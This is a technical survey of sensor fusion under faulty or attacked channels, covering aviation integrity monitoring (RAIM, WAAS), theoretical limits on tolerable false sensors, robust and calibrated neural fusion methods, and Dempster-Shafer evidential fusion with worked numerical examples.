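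Most aircraft that fly precision approaches by satellite also rely on ground stations, in addition to RAIM. These stations monitor the satellites and broadcast corrections. According to GPS World, they also identify measurements that are unsafe to use and supply error bounds for the others, which each aircraft uses to compute its own protection levels. The North American system is called WAAS. *WAAS PAN Report 90 v1.0*, from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, counts the system's most precise service as available when the protection levels are below 40 m horizontally and 35 m vertically.

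RAIM needs five satellites to detect a fault and six to identify the faulty satellite and continue without it, according to the FAA's *Chapter 1. Air Navigation*. A barometric altimeter can replace one of the satellites. The receiver gives one message when the measurements are inconsistent and the position may be wrong. It gives a different message when too few satellites are in view for the check, in which case the position may be right but can't be verified. After the second message, pilots have to monitor another means of navigation. If the loss of RAIM is predictable before departure, they have to use other equipment, change the route, or delay or cancel the flight.

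If the car's lidar drops out and the remaining camera may be faulty, there is no finite protection level, whereas a Kalman filter only reports a larger error when a channel is missing.

### The limit at half the channels

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how many false channels any method can tolerate. In their model, the state x changes according to a known linear rule, and p sensors report on it:

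x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

The vector e(t) is zero for unattacked sensors and can take any value for the attacked ones. The attacker controls the same q sensors throughout, and there is no noise.

If two different starting states, a and b, produce readings that differ on at most 2q sensors, those sensors can be split into two groups of at most q. If the true state is a, the attacker can make the first group report its readings under b. If the true state is b, the attacker can make the second group report its readings under a. The receiver gets the same data in both cases, so no algorithm can determine which state is the true one.

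The state can be recovered despite q false sensors only if every two distinct states give different readings on more than 2q sensors. Fawzi and colleagues prove that this condition is also sufficient. With p sensors in total, two states can differ on at most p, so q must be less than p/2. For example, if two of four identical sensors read 60 m and the other two read 70 m, either pair could be false. With a fifth sensor, and still at most two false, the majority reading would be correct.

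For almost all choices of A and C the limit is attainable, so a system with five sensors can tolerate two false ones. Once the number of time steps equals the number of quantities in the state, further readings cannot increase the number of false sensors a method can tolerate. The best method for finding the true state looks for the smallest set of attacked sensors that would explain the data, which in general takes impractically long. Fawzi and colleagues replace it with a faster optimization that may tolerate fewer attacks.

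The same argument explains why RAIM needs five satellites to detect a fault and six to correct one. At a single moment, two different solutions for the four unknowns can agree on as many as three satellites, so with n satellites they are guaranteed to differ on only n − 3. Correcting one fault requires them to differ on more than two satellites, so n must be at least six. Detecting one requires only that a single false reading cannot turn one solution's readings completely into another's. The solutions must therefore differ on more than one satellite, so n must be at least five. The half-of-channels limit is a best case, since a receiver with six satellites in view can correct only one false signal.

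Outside knowledge can make recovery easier. In Marzullo's train example, the system uses the commands sent to the train as an extra estimate of its position, which helps it detect faulty track sensors. The extra estimate has to be trustworthy, because otherwise it is another channel that may be false.

### Defending a fusion network

Neural networks that combine channels have no such guarantee by default. Marzullo's method counts each sensor once, however extreme its reading, but when a network averages features, a large enough false value in one channel can move the average by any amount.

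Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, explain why ordinary training does not correct this. Suppose a camera and a lidar carry the same information about distance. One model puts 90% of the weight on the lidar, and another splits it evenly. Both are perfect on clean data, so training does not favor the even split. If noise with variance σ² affects one sensor, the worst-case error variance is 0.81σ² for the uneven model and 0.25σ² for the even one.

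Their remedy adds noise to one source at a time during training and updates the network on whichever version gives the largest loss, alternating with clean examples. They tested it on a detector that uses camera and lidar data to find cars in KITTI, a set of recorded drives. They scored it by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both missed cars and false detections. On the easiest cars, the original detector scored 76.4 with clean data and 47.4 when noise was added to whichever source lowered the score more. Their training raised the noisy score to 71.7, while training with noise in both sources at once, rather than leaving one clean, raised it only to 61.5. On cars of moderate difficulty, their training lowered the clean score from 72.7 to 67.1. Training and testing used the same kind of noise, which favours the method.

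An attacker who chooses the worst possible change does far more damage than random noise. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) gave a detector three inputs from KITTI: a camera image and two depth maps, one from lidar and one computed from a pair of cameras. Average precision for cars was 93.5 on clean data, but fell to between 1.6 and 14.3 when they attacked any one input alone. Averaging the outputs of three separate networks did no better.

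Yang and colleagues' defence adds a small network that compares the features from all the inputs and estimates the probability that each one is the odd one out, or that none is. With three inputs, there are four fusion branches. Three each leave out a different input, and the fourth uses all of them. The final features are the average of the four branches' outputs, weighted by these probabilities. They trained and tested the defence against attacks designed with full knowledge of it. Car detection scores under attack rose to between 85.1 and 89.8, while scores on clean data fell by about three points. Detectors that left out the attacked input scored only slightly higher under attack, between 90.4 and 93.2.

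The defence was weaker when the inputs had less information in common. On videos of people cooking, with images, motion and sound as inputs, it identified the attacked input 73% to 89% of the time, compared with at least 93% on KITTI. It also falsely detected an attack in a third of the clean videos. Even the KITTI result depends on the attack affecting only one input. Two of KITTI's three inputs come from cameras, so glare or a dirty windscreen could corrupt a majority of them at once.

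Later work has mostly tried to prevent defences from protecting one channel at the expense of others. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) reports that training a fusion network against attacks on one channel can make it more vulnerable to attacks on the rest. To avoid this, *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) measures how strongly the network's loss reacts to small changes in each channel's features, then trains the network to reduce that sensitivity in all channels together.

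*Diverse via bounded Agreement* (2026) compares partly corrupted inputs with missing ones. Its tests corrupted one input at a time by deleting features, adding noise or blanking out segments. For radio-tag signals, a partly corrupted input could do more harm than a missing one, which supports designs that can reject a channel completely.

These defences improve measured performance, but they do not bound the error. Certified defences come closer to doing so. *Safety in Embodied AI* identifies MMCert as the first certified defence for models with several kinds of input. MMCert uses randomized smoothing, which runs a model on many randomly altered copies of an input and combines the results. A limited change to the input can shift the combined result only by a calculable amount, so the answer is provably stable up to a certain size of attack. A stable answer can still be wrong, and the guarantee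 no longer holds if the attacker changes more than the assumed amount.

For large models that handle images, sound and text, rejecting a bad channel is still mostly a proposal. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (August 2026) lists selective rejection and confidence-aware fusion as directions for future research. The *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) provides a way to test for them. It takes an image, a sound and a text about the same subject and replaces one, two or all three with material about other subjects. Human annotators judged that a model should decline to answer in about 98% of cases with all three replaced, but in at most 4% with two replaced, because the remaining original was usually enough. An integrity engineer would be far more cautious, because no fault-counting method could guarantee the answer when two of the three channels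 may be false.

### Choosing the fault count and the risk

Worst-case bounds can be too wide to act on. A car that treated every distance as uncertain by 11 m could hardly drive in traffic, and a planner might reasonably prefer the filter's 0.49 m, which is correct nearly all the time. According to GPS World, aviation's idea of integrity differs from what most users would expect. Aviation requires the risk to be low in the worst conditions that might be present, whereas many drivers would accept a risk that is low on average.

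Integrity engineers can reply that the bound's width comes from assumptions they have written down, so anyone who finds it too wide can dispute a particular number. The bounds below are for the camera and lidar, with a total risk of about one in ten million and the original gate.

| Assumption | Bound on the distance error |
|---|---|
| Neither sensor can be faulty | 2.6 m |
| One may be faulty, with a probability of one in a million | 6.9 m |
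| One may be faulty, with a probability of one in 10,000 | 11.3 m |
| As above, with a second 0.5 m sensor added | 2.8 m |
| Both may be faulty | No bound |

Evidence that lidar faults are rarer than assumed would justify a narrower bound. Adding a second accurate sensor can narrow the bound even more, as the fourth row shows. It lowers the ordinary error only from 0.49 m to 0.35 m but cuts the bound to a quarter, because the lidar no longer has to be checked against a much less accurate camera.

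Analysts have made this kind of argument about aviation's vertical alert limit. The lower figure of 10 m came from the performance of the older radio landing system. To justify 35 m, they assumed a constant height error of that size throughout the approach and checked that the aircraft would still clear obstacles, given that the pilot reads the decision height from a separate pressure altimeter. The Civil Aviation Authority of the Philippines notes that this analysis covered obstacles but not hard landings, so any system with a limit above 10 m needs its own safety study. In limited trials, touchdowns were consistently acceptable with errors below 15 m, but larger errors could significantly increase the crew's workload.

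The fault count is usually the assumption most open to challenge, because one cause can affect many channels. Eight cameras facing a low sun may all fail together, and a bound that allows for only one fault would then not hold. Satellite spoofing can falsify every signal consistently, which is why the FAA considers RAIM only partially effective against it. The fault count therefore has to reflect the number of channels that a single cause can corrupt.

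## Learning from data how far to trust each input

Estimation theorists need a figure for each sensor's error, and integrity engineers need a limit on how many channels can fail at once. For a camera facing a low sun, nobody can specify a realistic error model, because glare's effect depends on the scene, the lens, the exposure and the network that interprets the image. Deep-learning researchers instead train a network on many examples so that it learns how far to trust each channel for each input. The resulting confidence may be wrong, and the early evidence was discouraging.

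### Overconfident networks

Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer image classifier from 1998, with a 110-layer network on the same set of photographs. The newer network was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5%, against 4.9% for LeNet. They link the higher ECE to the training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer. A network that already classifies almost every training example correctly can still reduce this loss by becoming more confident. Raising the probability of a correct answer from 90% to 99%, for example, cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. Late in the training of one network, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27%, but the loss on those images rose because the network was becoming overconfident.

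These tests used clean images. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on 80 altered versions of the test set, made by applying 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased, for every method tested. The table gives the median ECE across the altered versions and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small photographs and ImageNet has a thousand classes of larger ones.

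| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling on clean images | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks that started training from different random values. On unfamiliar images the networks tend to disagree, which makes the average less confident. Five networks gave most of the benefit. The advantage did not extend to a set of online advertisements with scrambled categories, where the ensemble's median ECE was 10.0%, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 9.7%, and temperature scaling raised it to 11.3%.

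*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that most models were slightly overconfident on familiar data and more so on unfamiliar data. But in *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three recent image classifiers were underconfident on clean photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%. Distortion lowered these models' accuracy faster than their confidence, so the underconfidence shrank and ECE improved. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on clean images to 1.6%, but it also removes the underconfidence that offsets such models' loss of accuracy on distorted images. Under the strongest distortions, another of the three had an ECE 3.4 points higher with temperature scaling than without it.

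Artificial distortions may also be a poor guide to real ones. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with real changes in conditions, such as a different hospital scanner. Ensembles helped there too, as did starting from a large pretrained model. Calibration methods designed for changed conditions were not necessarily better than simpler ones, and improving calibration in new conditions often worsened it in familiar ones. In satellite images, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that a temperature chosen on clear images left one model's ECE almost unchanged under heavy cloud (0.400 before, 0.403 after). Replacing the output layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain away from its training data, roughly halved the overconfidence. Changing the training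 may also help. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports lower ECE than most competing methods at every level of distortion on CIFAR images.

Each of these classifiers had only one input. A car with both a camera and radar can use the radar when the camera image deteriorates, provided that its network has learned to do so.

### Training with channels missing

A network that always sees a camera and a radar together may learn to rely almost entirely on the camera. Modality dropout prevents this by deleting whole channels at random during training, usually by replacing them with zeros. Natalia Neverova and colleagues published a well-known version for gesture recognition, ModDrop, in 2015. A single network learns to handle every combination of channels in which at least one is present. *ModDrop++* (2022) gives the number of combinations as 2ᴷ − 1 for K channels, which is seven for three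 sensors and 255 for eight cameras. *A unified representation network for segmentation with missing modalities* (2019) drops many channels less often than it drops a few, and explains that the network has to compensate for the missing ones, presumably through features that several channels share.

In principle, the method also trains the network to output the right confidence. The usual training loss is lowest, on average, when the network outputs the true probability given the available inputs. Suppose radar alone identifies a van correctly 70% of the time. On training examples without the camera, a network that outputs 70% has an average loss of 0.61, and one that outputs 95% has a loss of 0.93. Training therefore pushes the confidence towards 70% for that combination of channels, without an explicit error model.

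In practice the argument has gaps. Networks can overfit the loss, as Guo and colleagues found. Training also deletes the camera input at random, whereas a real camera may fail mostly at night or in glare, when the scene is different or harder for the other sensors. And replacing the input with zeros teaches the network to handle an absent camera, but not one that produces a white image. *Self-attention fusion for audiovisual emotion recognition with incomplete data* (2022) addresses part of this last problem by sometimes weakening a channel or replacing it with random noise instead of zeros. These variants still cover only the kinds of damage that the designers chose.

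Researchers have mostly tested modality dropout by measuring its effect on accuracy. *Modality Dropout for Multimodal Device Directed Speech Detection* (2023) found that the technique made a speech system more robust when 30% of the scores and features going into the fusion step were missing. *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (2024) compared dropping each channel at a fixed rate with adapting the rate during training. Both methods helped "to some extent", and the adaptive version helped more.

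### Weighting each channel by its uncertainty

Modality dropout leaves the network to work out internally which channels to use. Late fusion makes the choice visible as a set of weights on the channels' separate predictions, and these weights can change from one input to the next. A simple rule, which *Dynamic Emotion and Personality Profiling for Multimodal Deception Detection* (2026) uses, is

wₘ = (1/σₘ) / Σⱼ (1/σⱼ)

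Here σₘ is the estimated uncertainty of channel m. The rule resembles inverse-variance weighting, but a network computes σₘ for every input. The network is trained to make σₘ match the loss of that channel's own prediction.

*UNO* (Tian, Cheung and colleagues, 2019) describes an early system of this type, designed for damage that did not occur in training. The system measures each channel's uncertainty in several ways and uses it to flatten that channel's output probabilities. According to the survey *Multimodal Fusion on Low-quality Data* (2024), it uses whichever measure shows the most uncertainty. It then combines the channels with a "noisy-or" rule, which gives a class a high score if at least one channel strongly supports it. In a simulated driving environment, it labelled the parts of a scene significantly better than earlier fusion networks under a range of degradations.

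Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Dynamic Fusion for Low-Quality Multimodal Data*, worked out when changing the weights helps. For a task with two possible answers, they proved that with high probability

expected loss ≤ Σₘ E[wₘ] × (training lossₘ + complexityₘ) + Σₘ Cov(wₘ, ℓₘ) + sampling term

E[wₘ] is the average weight of channel m, ℓₘ is the loss of that channel's classifier, and the complexity term measures how easily the classifier could fit random labels. The covariance is zero for fixed weights. If each weight instead varies around the same average and falls when its channel's loss rises, the covariance is negative and the bound is lower.

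For example, suppose half of a car's inputs are clear, with a camera loss of 0.2, and half are foggy, with a camera loss of 1.8. The radar's loss is always 1.0. With fixed weights of one half, the camera and the radar each contribute 0.5 to the average weighted loss, for a total of 1.0. If the camera instead gets a weight of 0.8 in clear air and 0.2 in fog, and the radar gets the rest, both average weights are still one half, but the camera's contribution falls to 0.26 and the total to 0.76. The reduction of 0.24 comes entirely from the covariance term. Under the theorem, this weighting lowers an upper limit on the error, which does not guarantee that the error itself falls. The theorem also assumes that the system can tell when a channel's loss is high.

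For that, Zhang and colleagues' method, quality-aware multimodal fusion, uses an energy score:

energy = −T × log Σₖ exp(fₖ / T)

The fₖ are the classifier's raw scores for the possible answers, and T is a constant. With T = 1, scores of 8 and 1 give an energy of −8.0, and scores of 1.5 and 1 give −2.0. The channel gets less weight for the second input, which has the higher energy. Energy alone was not reliable enough, so the method adds a training term. Networks eventually fit even noisy examples, but more slowly. The method therefore records each channel's average loss over part of the training, and the added term penalizes the network if a channel with a higher average loss gets a higher weight.

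They tested the method by adding random noise to half of the channels. On NYU Depth V2, a set of indoor scenes with colour and depth images, the strongest noise in the main comparison reduced the accuracy of late fusion with fixed weights from 69.1% to 52.0%, and that of quality-aware fusion from 70.1% to 55.6%. On photographs of food with accompanying text, they blanked out words instead of adding noise to them. Under the strongest corruption, fixed weights scored 58.0% and quality-aware fusion scored 62.2%. The quality-aware weights also followed the losses more closely than the energy score alone did, with absolute correlations of 0.74 and 0.51 on the food data.

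It is less clear that the changing weights produced the gain. On the indoor scenes under the same noise, the weights alone gave 55.1% and the added training term alone gave 55.4%, so either one achieved nearly all of the improvement.

### Letting the other channels' losses count

*Predictive Dynamic Fusion* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2024) extends the covariance argument. If the weights add up to one, any weight taken from the camera must go to the other channels, so the radar's weight should rise with the camera's loss as well as fall with its own. The paper's bound contains both covariances, and it is lowest when the radar's weight has a positive covariance with the camera's loss and a negative one with the radar's own loss. These two conditions are equivalent when there are only two channels, because the radar's weight is then one minus the camera's, but they are separate when there are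 three or more.

A system in use doesn't know its losses, because it doesn't know the right answer. Cao and colleagues train a small network for each channel to predict p, the probability that the channel gives to the true answer. They predict p instead of the loss, −log p, because the loss has no upper limit and most of its values are bunched close to zero. The method then calculates the weights in four steps:

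1. Take p as the channel's own confidence.
2. Divide the other channels' predicted losses by the total predicted loss, which gives a number that rises when the others are doing badly.
3. Add the two numbers, and reduce the sum if the channel's output probabilities are more evenly spread than the other channel's.
4. Convert the sums into weights that add up to one, using the softmax function, which makes each weight proportional to the exponential of its sum.

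Suppose the predicted p is 0.9 for the camera and 0.6 for the radar. The losses are 0.11 and 0.51, so the second step gives 0.83 for the camera and 0.17 for the radar. The sums are 1.73 and 0.77, and without the reduction in step 3 the camera gets 72% of the weight. Since each sum lies between 0 and 2, each of two channels gets at least 12%. The method can therefore reduce the weight of a useless camera without being able to ignore it entirely, which matters because a partly corrupted input can do more harm than a missing one.

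On the indoor scenes with the strongest noise, Predictive Dynamic Fusion was 62.6% accurate and late fusion with fixed weights was 60.6% accurate. Cao and colleagues also reran quality-aware fusion, which scored 60.2%. Zhang and colleagues had measured a 3.6-point advantage for quality-aware fusion over fixed weights, but the rerun did not reproduce it, and both methods scored much higher than in the original test. Details of the training setup evidently affect these results more than the choice of weighting rule.

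The gain was larger for recognizing emotions from faces and voices. Strong noise reduced fixed-weight fusion to 39.2%, below the 43.0% of a system that used only the voice, while Predictive Dynamic Fusion reached 47.8%. But when the researchers varied the noise over time, which is closer to real conditions, fixed weights scored 60.8% and Predictive Dynamic Fusion scored 61.4%.

### Reliability scores in 2026

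A channel can also lose only part of its content. In *Rethinking Modality Reliability in Multimodal Sentiment Analysis with Incomplete Observations*, Meng, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied systems that judge a speaker's sentiment from the words, voice and face in a video clip. They erased between 0% and 90% of the time steps. Their network gives each channel a reliability score between 0 and 1, based on the channel's features, the fraction of the channel that remains, and how well its features agree with the other channels. The score controls how much information the channel passes to the others, and then contributes to the channel's weight in the final answer.

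Nobody can label the true reliability of a damaged recording, so the training target is

target = exp(−|channel's prediction − prediction from the complete clip|)

The target is 1 if the two predictions agree and 0.37 if they differ by one point on the sentiment scale. The score therefore measures agreement with the network's own prediction on undamaged data, so a channel that matches that prediction gets a target of 1 even when the prediction is wrong.

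The method's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false ones, averaged 73.3 across all rates of erasure on a standard set of clips. P-RMF, an earlier method that models uncertainty, averaged 71.7. Both methods were trained at the same rate of erasure they were tested on, an advantage that a car entering fog does not have. In a second test, the networks were trained on complete clips and then tested with one or two whole channels missing. The new method had the best average, 81.7 against 80.4 for the next best, but with only the face available it scored 61.7, while P-RMF scored 70.3.

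*Multimodal Learning on Low-Quality Data with Conformal Predictive Self-Calibration* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that estimates reliability within each channel. It splits the channel's features into components and uses each component to produce a set of plausible answers. A component scores well if the correct answer ranks high in its set. The method builds the channel's features from the highest-scoring components and gives more influence to training examples whose components are reliable. With strong random noise on the indoor scenes, it was 57.3% accurate, compared with 55.6% in Zhang and colleagues' original test of quality-aware fusion. With "salt-and-pepper" noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, the accuracies were 47.4% and 45.7%.

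### Accuracy and calibration

Most of these experiments did not test whether the confidence was right.

| Method | Corruption | Comparison | Result | Was confidence tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-aware fusion (Zhang and colleagues) | Random noise in half of the channels | 52.0% (fixed weights) | 55.6% | No, only accuracy and how well weights followed losses |
| Predictive Dynamic Fusion (Cao and colleagues) | The same | 60.6% (fixed weights) | 62.6% | No, only accuracy |
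| Reliability-calibrated fusion (Meng and colleagues) | Erasing 0–90% of time steps | F1 of 71.7 (P-RMF) | F1 of 73.3 | No, only accuracy and prediction error |
| Conformal Predictive Self-Calibration (Jiang and colleagues) | Random noise | 55.6% (quality-aware fusion) | 57.3% | Coverage during training, but only accuracy under noise |

In this literature, "calibration" often means something other than calibrated uncertainty. Cao and colleagues use it for adjusting one channel's weight relative to another's, and Meng and colleagues for pulling the features of a damaged clip towards those of the complete one. *Calibrating Multimodal Test-Time Adaptation under Reliability and Availability Modality Shifts* (2026) uses it for a correction to the network's raw scores, evaluated by accuracy. Jiang and colleagues do report a calibration-like measure. During training on the emotion data, the sets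 of answers from sound and from video approached their target coverage of 80%. This doesn't show what happens to coverage when one of the two inputs is noisy.

A few studies of missing inputs measure calibration. *SimMLM* (2025) reports the lowest ECE in every setting it tested, using a training loss that compares predictions from more and fewer inputs (a related method directly penalizes confidence that rises when an input is removed). *Privileged On-Policy Distillation for Calibrated Alzheimer's Diagnosis With Missing Modalities* (2026) measures ECE and fits a temperature separately for each of seven combinations of patient data, three of which never occur in its main dataset. For example, if a network with only radar reports 90% confidence on a two-way choice but is right 70% of the time, a temperature of about 2.6 lowers its confidence to 70% without changing its confidence when the camera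 is also available. The system uses the presence mask to choose a temperature, so the method does not extend to channels that are present but degraded. The study also tests the temperatures on patients from other sources without refitting them, a much harder test than most fusion papers attempt.

Good average calibration can also hide errors in systems with several inputs. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) tested three networks that combine different kinds of clinical data. Their average calibration errors were about 2% to 11% across all patients, but 66% to 72% for patients who had the condition.

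### Objections to learned weights

The most obvious weakness is training and testing with simulated damage, since random noise in a depth image has little in common with snow on a lens. Zhang and colleagues trained without any added noisy data, so their method could not have memorized the test corruption. They expect a damaged channel to look unfamiliar and therefore to get a high uncertainty. This requires networks to become less confident on unfamiliar inputs, but Ovadia and colleagues found that most methods trained on images of digits were confidently wrong when tested on images of something else entirely. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their weights followed the losses only mildly on both sets of indoor scenes, and that detecting unfamiliar data is provably impossible to learn in some settings.

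The uncertainty estimate often comes from the channel whose quality is in doubt. An energy score for the camera is computed from the camera classifier's output, so an image that makes the classifier confidently wrong also leads to a high weight for the camera. Meng and colleagues address this by comparing the channels. Removing this comparison lowered F1 from 73.3 to 72.0, while removing the channel's own quality features lowered it only to 72.5. *Context-specific Credibility-aware Multimodal Fusion with Conditional Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) describes another option, which measures how much the final probabilities change when the system leaves out a channel, and argues that this credibility should depend on the context. Comparing channels helps, but it has limits familiar from sensor fusion. Disagreement between two channels doesn't show which one is wrong, and two cameras facing the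 same sun may agree when both are wrong.

*Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* (2026) points out that existing methods for changing the weights assume the network starts out relying equally on every channel, although training has often made it dependent on one. Dynamic weights can then do worse than fixed ones.

Even perfect weights only compare the channels with each other, and the driver also needs to know whether any of them is good enough. The inverse-uncertainty rule gives the camera 67% of the weight when the uncertainties are 0.2 for the camera and 0.4 for the radar, and also when they are 2 and 4. Predictive Dynamic Fusion likewise splits the weight evenly between two equally good channels and between two equally bad ones. The fused output may still be uncertain when both channels are damaged, but only if they lower their own confidence. For example, averaging two channels that each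 report 55% confidence gives 55%.

A better reply is to stop forcing the weights to add up to one. *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026) multiplies each channel's inverse variance by a reliability r between 0 and 1. For the car's camera and lidar, with errors of 2 m and 0.5 m, this gives

1/σ² = r₁/2² + r₂/0.5²

If both reliabilities are 1, the error is 0.49 m, as before. If both fall to 0.25, the lidar still has 94% of the weight, but the reported error doubles to 0.97 m. Lowering only the lidar's reliability to 1/64 gives 1.8 m, the correct figure for the fog example. The study proves that reducing a channel's reliability can never make the fused estimate more certain. Its results do not assume that the learned reliabilities detect corruption, so they do not guarantee that the network will assign the lidar 1/64 in fog.

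Classifiers can use the same idea. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) computes a channel's reliability from how evenly its probabilities are spread, with 0 for a completely even spread and 1 for certainty. The method multiplies the logarithm of each channel's probabilities by that channel's reliability, then adds the results across channels. It can flag a recording as noisy when the reliabilities are close to zero. If two channels each favour the same answer by 60% to 40%, their reliabilities are only 0.03 and the fused confidence is 51%. But if a camera is blinded by glare and its channel gives 95% to the wrong answer, that channel's reliability is 0.71 and the recording is not flagged.

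## Reporting ignorance or a set of answers instead of one probability

When a car reports a 50% probability that a van is ahead, its sensors may have provided strong evidence both for and against, or no evidence at all. Two groups of researchers therefore think a single probability is the wrong thing to report. Evidential methods add a second number that measures how much evidence is lacking. Conformal prediction replaces the probability with a set of answers that includes the correct one a chosen fraction of the time.

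### Leaving belief unassigned

Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer developed into a general framework in 1976, lets a source leave some of its belief unassigned. Suppose a camera gives 0.6 to "van" and 0.1 to "steel plate" and leaves 0.3 unassigned. The belief in a van is 0.6, and its plausibility is 0.9, because the unassigned 0.3 doesn't count against a van. An ordinary probability distribution would have to divide the 0.3 between the two answers.

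In 2018 Murat Sensoy and colleagues built this idea into the output of a neural network, an approach called evidential deep learning. Instead of probabilities, the network outputs an amount of evidence eₖ, zero or more, for each of K classes. These amounts define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely each possible set of class probabilities is. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Trusted Multi-View Classification*, use the following formulas:

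αₖ = eₖ + 1

S = α₁ + … + α_K

bₖ = eₖ / S

u = K / S

pₖ = αₖ / S

The αₖ are the parameters of the Dirichlet distribution, and S is its total strength. For class k, bₖ is the belief and pₖ is the expected probability. The vacuity u is the share of belief left unassigned, so u and the beliefs add up to one. Three of the paper's examples, with three classes each, show what u adds.

| Evidence for the three classes | S | Highest probability | Vacuity u |
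|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 1, 1 | 45 | 91% | 0.07 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 18 | 33% | 0.17 |
| Almost none | 3 | 33% | 1.00 |

The last two rows have the same probabilities, but only the last one describes a network that has seen nothing useful.

The network is trained on ordinary labelled examples. The main part of the loss is the usual logarithmic loss, averaged over the Dirichlet distribution. A second part penalizes evidence for the wrong classes, and its weight increases gradually so that the network doesn't learn to report no evidence for any class.

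### Fusing beliefs

Han and colleagues give each channel its own evidential output and combine the outputs with Dempster's rule. For two channels,

C = sum of b¹ᵢ × b²ⱼ over all pairs of different classes i and j

bₖ = (b¹ₖ b²ₖ + b¹ₖ u² + b²ₖ u¹) / (1 − C)

u = u¹ u² / (1 − C)

The superscripts number the channels, and C measures the conflict between them. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Trusted Multi-View Classification with Dynamic Evidential Fusion* that the rule combines the compatible parts of the two sets of beliefs and ignores the conflicting parts. Dividing by 1 − C makes the remaining parts sum to one again.

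An absent channel has no evidence, so its beliefs are all zero and its vacuity u is 1. With these values, the formulas give C = 0 and leave the other channel's beliefs and vacuity unchanged. The system therefore doesn't have to guess the missing input or use a special rule to handle it.

The combined vacuity can be too low when both channels are present and disagree. Suppose the camera assigns a belief of 0.9 to "van", the radar assigns 0.9 to "plate", and each has a vacuity of 0.1. The conflict C is 0.81, so each answer gets a belief of 0.09 / 0.19 = 0.47 and the vacuity is 0.01 / 0.19 = 0.05. The resulting 50% probability of a van is reasonable, but the system reports less ignorance than either channel did alone. If the radar failed completely, the vacuity would rise to 0.1.

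Conflict does leave more ignorance than agreement, which would have given a vacuity of 0.01. But it can never raise vacuity above the level of the better channel. In terms of evidence, Dempster's rule is equivalent to

eₖ = e¹ₖ + e²ₖ + e¹ₖ e²ₖ / K

This formula never subtracts evidence. The camera has 18 units for the van and the radar has 18 for the plate, so the fused output has 18 for each. Every channel with any evidence, even a broken one, increases S and lowers u.

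Low vacuity is defensible if the scene really is ambiguous, because vacuity measures missing evidence and the car has plenty of evidence, although it points both ways. If one of the sensors is faulty, its 18 units are not evidence about the road, and a driver who sees a low vacuity is misinformed.

### Repairs for conflicting channels

*Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (2026) traces decades of work on this problem to a paradox that Lotfi Zadeh described. In a version with the car, the camera gives 0.99 to "van" and 0.01 to "pedestrian", the radar gives 0.99 to "plate" and 0.01 to "pedestrian", and neither leaves any belief unassigned. Dempster's rule then gives "pedestrian" a belief of 1, although each sensor gave it only 0.01. Evidential networks are less exposed to this because they always leave some belief unassigned.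 If each sensor has a vacuity of just 0.001, taken from its main answer, "pedestrian" gets 6% of the fused belief.

Ronald Yager's 1987 repair moves the conflict into the unassigned belief instead of removing it by rescaling. In 1988, Didier Dubois and Henri Prade proposed a finer version, which would assign the conflict to "van or plate" and so still count it against the pedestrian. *EvidentialRAG* (2026), which combines text passages that a language model has retrieved, moves an adjustable share of the conflict into the unassigned belief. The table applies these rules to the camera and radar.

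| Case | Belief in van | Belief in plate | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Both say van, Dempster's rule | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Conflict, Dempster's rule | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Conflict, half moved to ignorance | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Conflict, Yager's rule | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 |

All three conflict rows imply a 50% probability of a van, so the choice of rule affects only the reported ignorance.

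With more than two channels, the result of Yager's rule can depend on the order in which the system fuses them. Suppose a lidar also puts 0.9 on "van". If the system fuses the camera with the radar and then adds the lidar, the ignorance is 0.16. If it fuses the camera with the lidar and then adds the radar, the ignorance is 0.89. Combining all three before moving the conflicting mass to ignorance removes this dependence, but the ignorance is then 0.89, which seems too high when two of the three sensors agree.

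Some researchers still prefer Dempster's rule. *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (2026) argues that its normalization penalizes conflicting evidence, including conflict from sensor failure. But in the example, dividing by 0.19 multiplies both the beliefs and the vacuity by 5.3, so it shifts no weight from belief to ignorance.

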